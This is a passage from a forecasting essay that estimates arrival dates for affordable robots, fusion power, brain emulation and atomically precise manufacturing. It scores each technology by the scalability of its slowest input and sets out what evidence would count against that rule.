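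Current robots are far too unreliable to leave alone in a kitchen. Xiaomi's model succeeded just over 57% of the time on a simulated household benchmark, where the previous best was 46.6%. It averaged a 75% success rate on four difficult tasks with real robots, after less than ten hours of practice data per task.

Manufacturing is probably a smaller problem than data. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, and robot makers can buy motors, batteries and cameras that the car and phone industries have made cheap. Humanoid robots are much rarer, with perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 shipped in 2025. If shipments doubled every year, they would pass 10 million a year around 2035.

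The slowest input for affordable robots is practice in the physical world, including failures and delicate work. It scores 8 out of 10 for scalability because its supply is growing very fast, thousands of people can collect it at once, and each attempt takes minutes. It loses one point on price because robot hours are still expensive, and another on outside demand because few other industries pay for recordings of this practice. A reasonable median arrival date for affordable robots is 2036, with an 80% range of 2031 to 2051. The early dates apply if human video can replace most robot hours, and the late dates apply if the last few percent of reliability takes enormous amounts of data.

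### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It becomes affordable when electricity companies order new plants without special subsidies for fusion.

In one sense, fusion has already had its first demonstration. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, according to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility’s ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion*. The facility had aimed to do this by 2012. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was a long way from producing electricity. They could also fire only occasionally, whereas a laser power plant would have to hit about ten pellets every second.

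Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, expects SPARC to be the next machine to pass this milestone. His company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building it near Boston. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds the hot fuel in place with magnets. The Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company's marketing chief said SPARC was about 70% complete and would start in 2027. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that by late July it was about 80% complete, and that the chief executive had no update on the date. At that pace, the remaining 20% would take until the second half of 2027, though the last part of such a project often takes longest.

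The company also plans a power plant in Virginia called ARC, which would turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of electricity for the grid in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). ITER, the large international tokamak in France, should start operating only in 2034 and may begin using deuterium-tritium fuel a few years later, according to Physics Today's *Harnessing energy from laser fusion*.

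A fusion plant that works may still be too expensive. In *Too cheap to meter?*, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) collected cost estimates from 56 studies. For magnetic fusion, the average estimated construction cost was about $12,600 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,100 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars. The studies typically assumed that the first plant would take eight years to build and later ones six. In the resulting simulations, electricity cost about $207 per megawatt-hour from a first plant and $115 from a tenth.

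For the tenth plant to cost half as much as the first, the cost would have to fall by about 20% with each doubling of the number built. Where conventional nuclear plants did get cheaper with experience, their cost fell by 2–15% per doubling. At a rate of 10%, the cost of a fusion plant would reach $6,100 at about the 120th plant, not the tenth, and at 5% it would take more than 18,000 plants. Böhnlein and colleagues consider the assumed learning rates infeasible. However, all of these fusion costs come from designs on paper, because no commercial fusion plant exists.

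Developers can buy several of fusion's inputs. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (2026) identifies the most expensive component as magnets for tokamaks, lasers for plants that fire them at fuel pellets, and pulsed electrical power for hybrids of the two. Factories can make more of all three. Money is also available, since Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion, about 30% of what Power Magazine says the whole industry has raised.

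Tritium is harder to get. A plant the size of ARC would burn roughly 60 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, about twice the world's civilian stock. The plant would therefore have to make its own by surrounding the fuel with lithium, and nobody has done this in a working power plant.

The lowest-scoring input, at 1 out of 10, is experience from full-size plants. Developers need it to learn how well tritium production works, how quickly neutrons damage the walls and how often the machine breaks down. The single point is for parallel use, because companies could run several plants at once. But each plant costs billions of dollars, and if ten are built at the same time, developers can't use the mistakes made in one to improve the others before construction.

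This input largely determines the date. Suppose SPARC works in 2028 and the first power plant takes eight years to build, so it starts in 2036. If developers then operate each generation for two years before spending six years building the next, the second generation would start in 2044 and the third in 2052. Allowing for some delay, a reasonable median for affordable fusion is 2055, with an 80% range of 2042 to 2080.

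Published views on when fusion will arrive vary even more. About 30 American companies are working on fusion, and several say they could connect to the grid in the 2030s, according to the American Nuclear Society's *In transition*. In European modelling described by MIT, fusion spreads from 2035 and grows again in the 2050s and 2060s as it replaces old wind farms. Inference's *The quest for fusion energy* calls practical fusion electricity unlikely within half a century.

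### Emulation and atomically precise manufacturing

Emulation becomes affordable when an emulated person who can learn and remember costs less per hour than a skilled professional. The slowest input to emulation is experiments on living neurons, especially those that show how synapses change. These experiments score 4 out of 10, with one point each for supply growth, parallel use, trial cycle and outside demand. Laboratories can run many at once and medical funding covers some of them, but each is expensive and may take weeks.

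A reasonable median is 2067, with an 80% range of 2043 to 2125. This is later than Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation because running costs also have to fall. The range starts as early as 2043 because AI might be able to predict the results of most experiments, and extends to 2125 because the rules of learning might differ between types of neuron.

For atomically precise manufacturing, the threshold is selling precisely built materials by the kilogram at a price ordinary industrial customers will pay. The slowest input is machines that position molecules. It scores 1 out of 10, earning its one point for the trial cycle because chemists can design and test a new tool in months rather than years. Even with a 93% success rate at placing pairs of carbon atoms, there would still be too few machines for a factory, which would need millions.

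The median here is 2082, and the 80% range runs from 2042 to after 2200. The early end of that range depends on Drexler's plan for devices made of protein or DNA. If chemists could make working positioners by the gram, the score would rise several points at once.

### Combining the estimates

| Technology | Slowest input | Score | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | Practice in the physical world | 8 | 2036 | 2031–2051 |
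| Fusion power | Experience from full-size plants | 1 | 2055 | 2042–2080 |
| Human brain emulation | Experiments on living neurons | 4 | 2067 | 2043–2125 |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Machines that position molecules | 1 | 2082 | 2042–after 2200 |

The dates assume that all four technologies will arrive eventually. The ranges correspond to a σ of 0.7 for robots and emulation, 0.5 for fusion and 1.0 for atomically precise manufacturing, where the remaining distance is least certain.

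If the waits are independent, robots have an 88% chance of arriving before fusion and about a 79% chance of arriving before all of the other three. The rest of the order is much less certain. Fusion has a 66% chance of arriving before emulation, and emulation has a 60% chance of arriving before atomically precise manufacturing. The chance that all four arrive in the table's order is only about 28%.

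Advanced AI could bring several of the arrival dates forward together, which would usually make the order more certain. But it might help emulation more than fusion, because it could replace some experiments on neurons more easily than it could speed up building a power plant. If AI halved the median wait for emulation and left fusion unchanged, emulation would have a 65% chance of arriving first.

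The forecasts for fusion and emulation also depend on more than their scores. Fusion has the lower score but the earlier median arrival date, because its developers are already building machines close to the necessary size, while nobody has emulated even a worm. The strong claim in its simplest form, that technologies with more scalable inputs arrive earlier, would put emulation first.

### What would count against the rule

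If robots arrive first, that will only weakly support the rule. Robots also have early customers, a close connection to AI and plenty of investors, so most rival explanations predict the same result.

Comparing fusion with emulation is a better test, because fusion has raised about $13 billion and emulation far less. If affordable fusion arrives first, that will be evidence against the simple rule and for using money or distance to predict arrival. If emulation arrives first, that will be much stronger evidence for scalable inputs, provided that emulation has not overtaken fusion in funding by then.

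Some evidence could come much sooner. Suppose developers have trained robots on 10 million hours of varied practice by 2031, but the robots still fail at a quarter of ordinary household tasks. The input would have scaled without producing the expected result, and the rule would have failed in the case where it should work best. It would also count against the rule if developers used a large budget to produce a learning mouse emulation by the mid-2030s without any big improvement in recording or in experiments on living neurons. That would suggest that money had been the real limit on emulation.

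The rule could also be true but useless for forecasting if scores change too quickly. DNA sequencing would have scored badly in 1995 and well fifteen years later. If a forecaster repeats the scoring in 2036 and two of the four slowest inputs have changed by three points or more, then the 2026 scores described each field at the time but can't be used to predict which technology will arrive first decades later.
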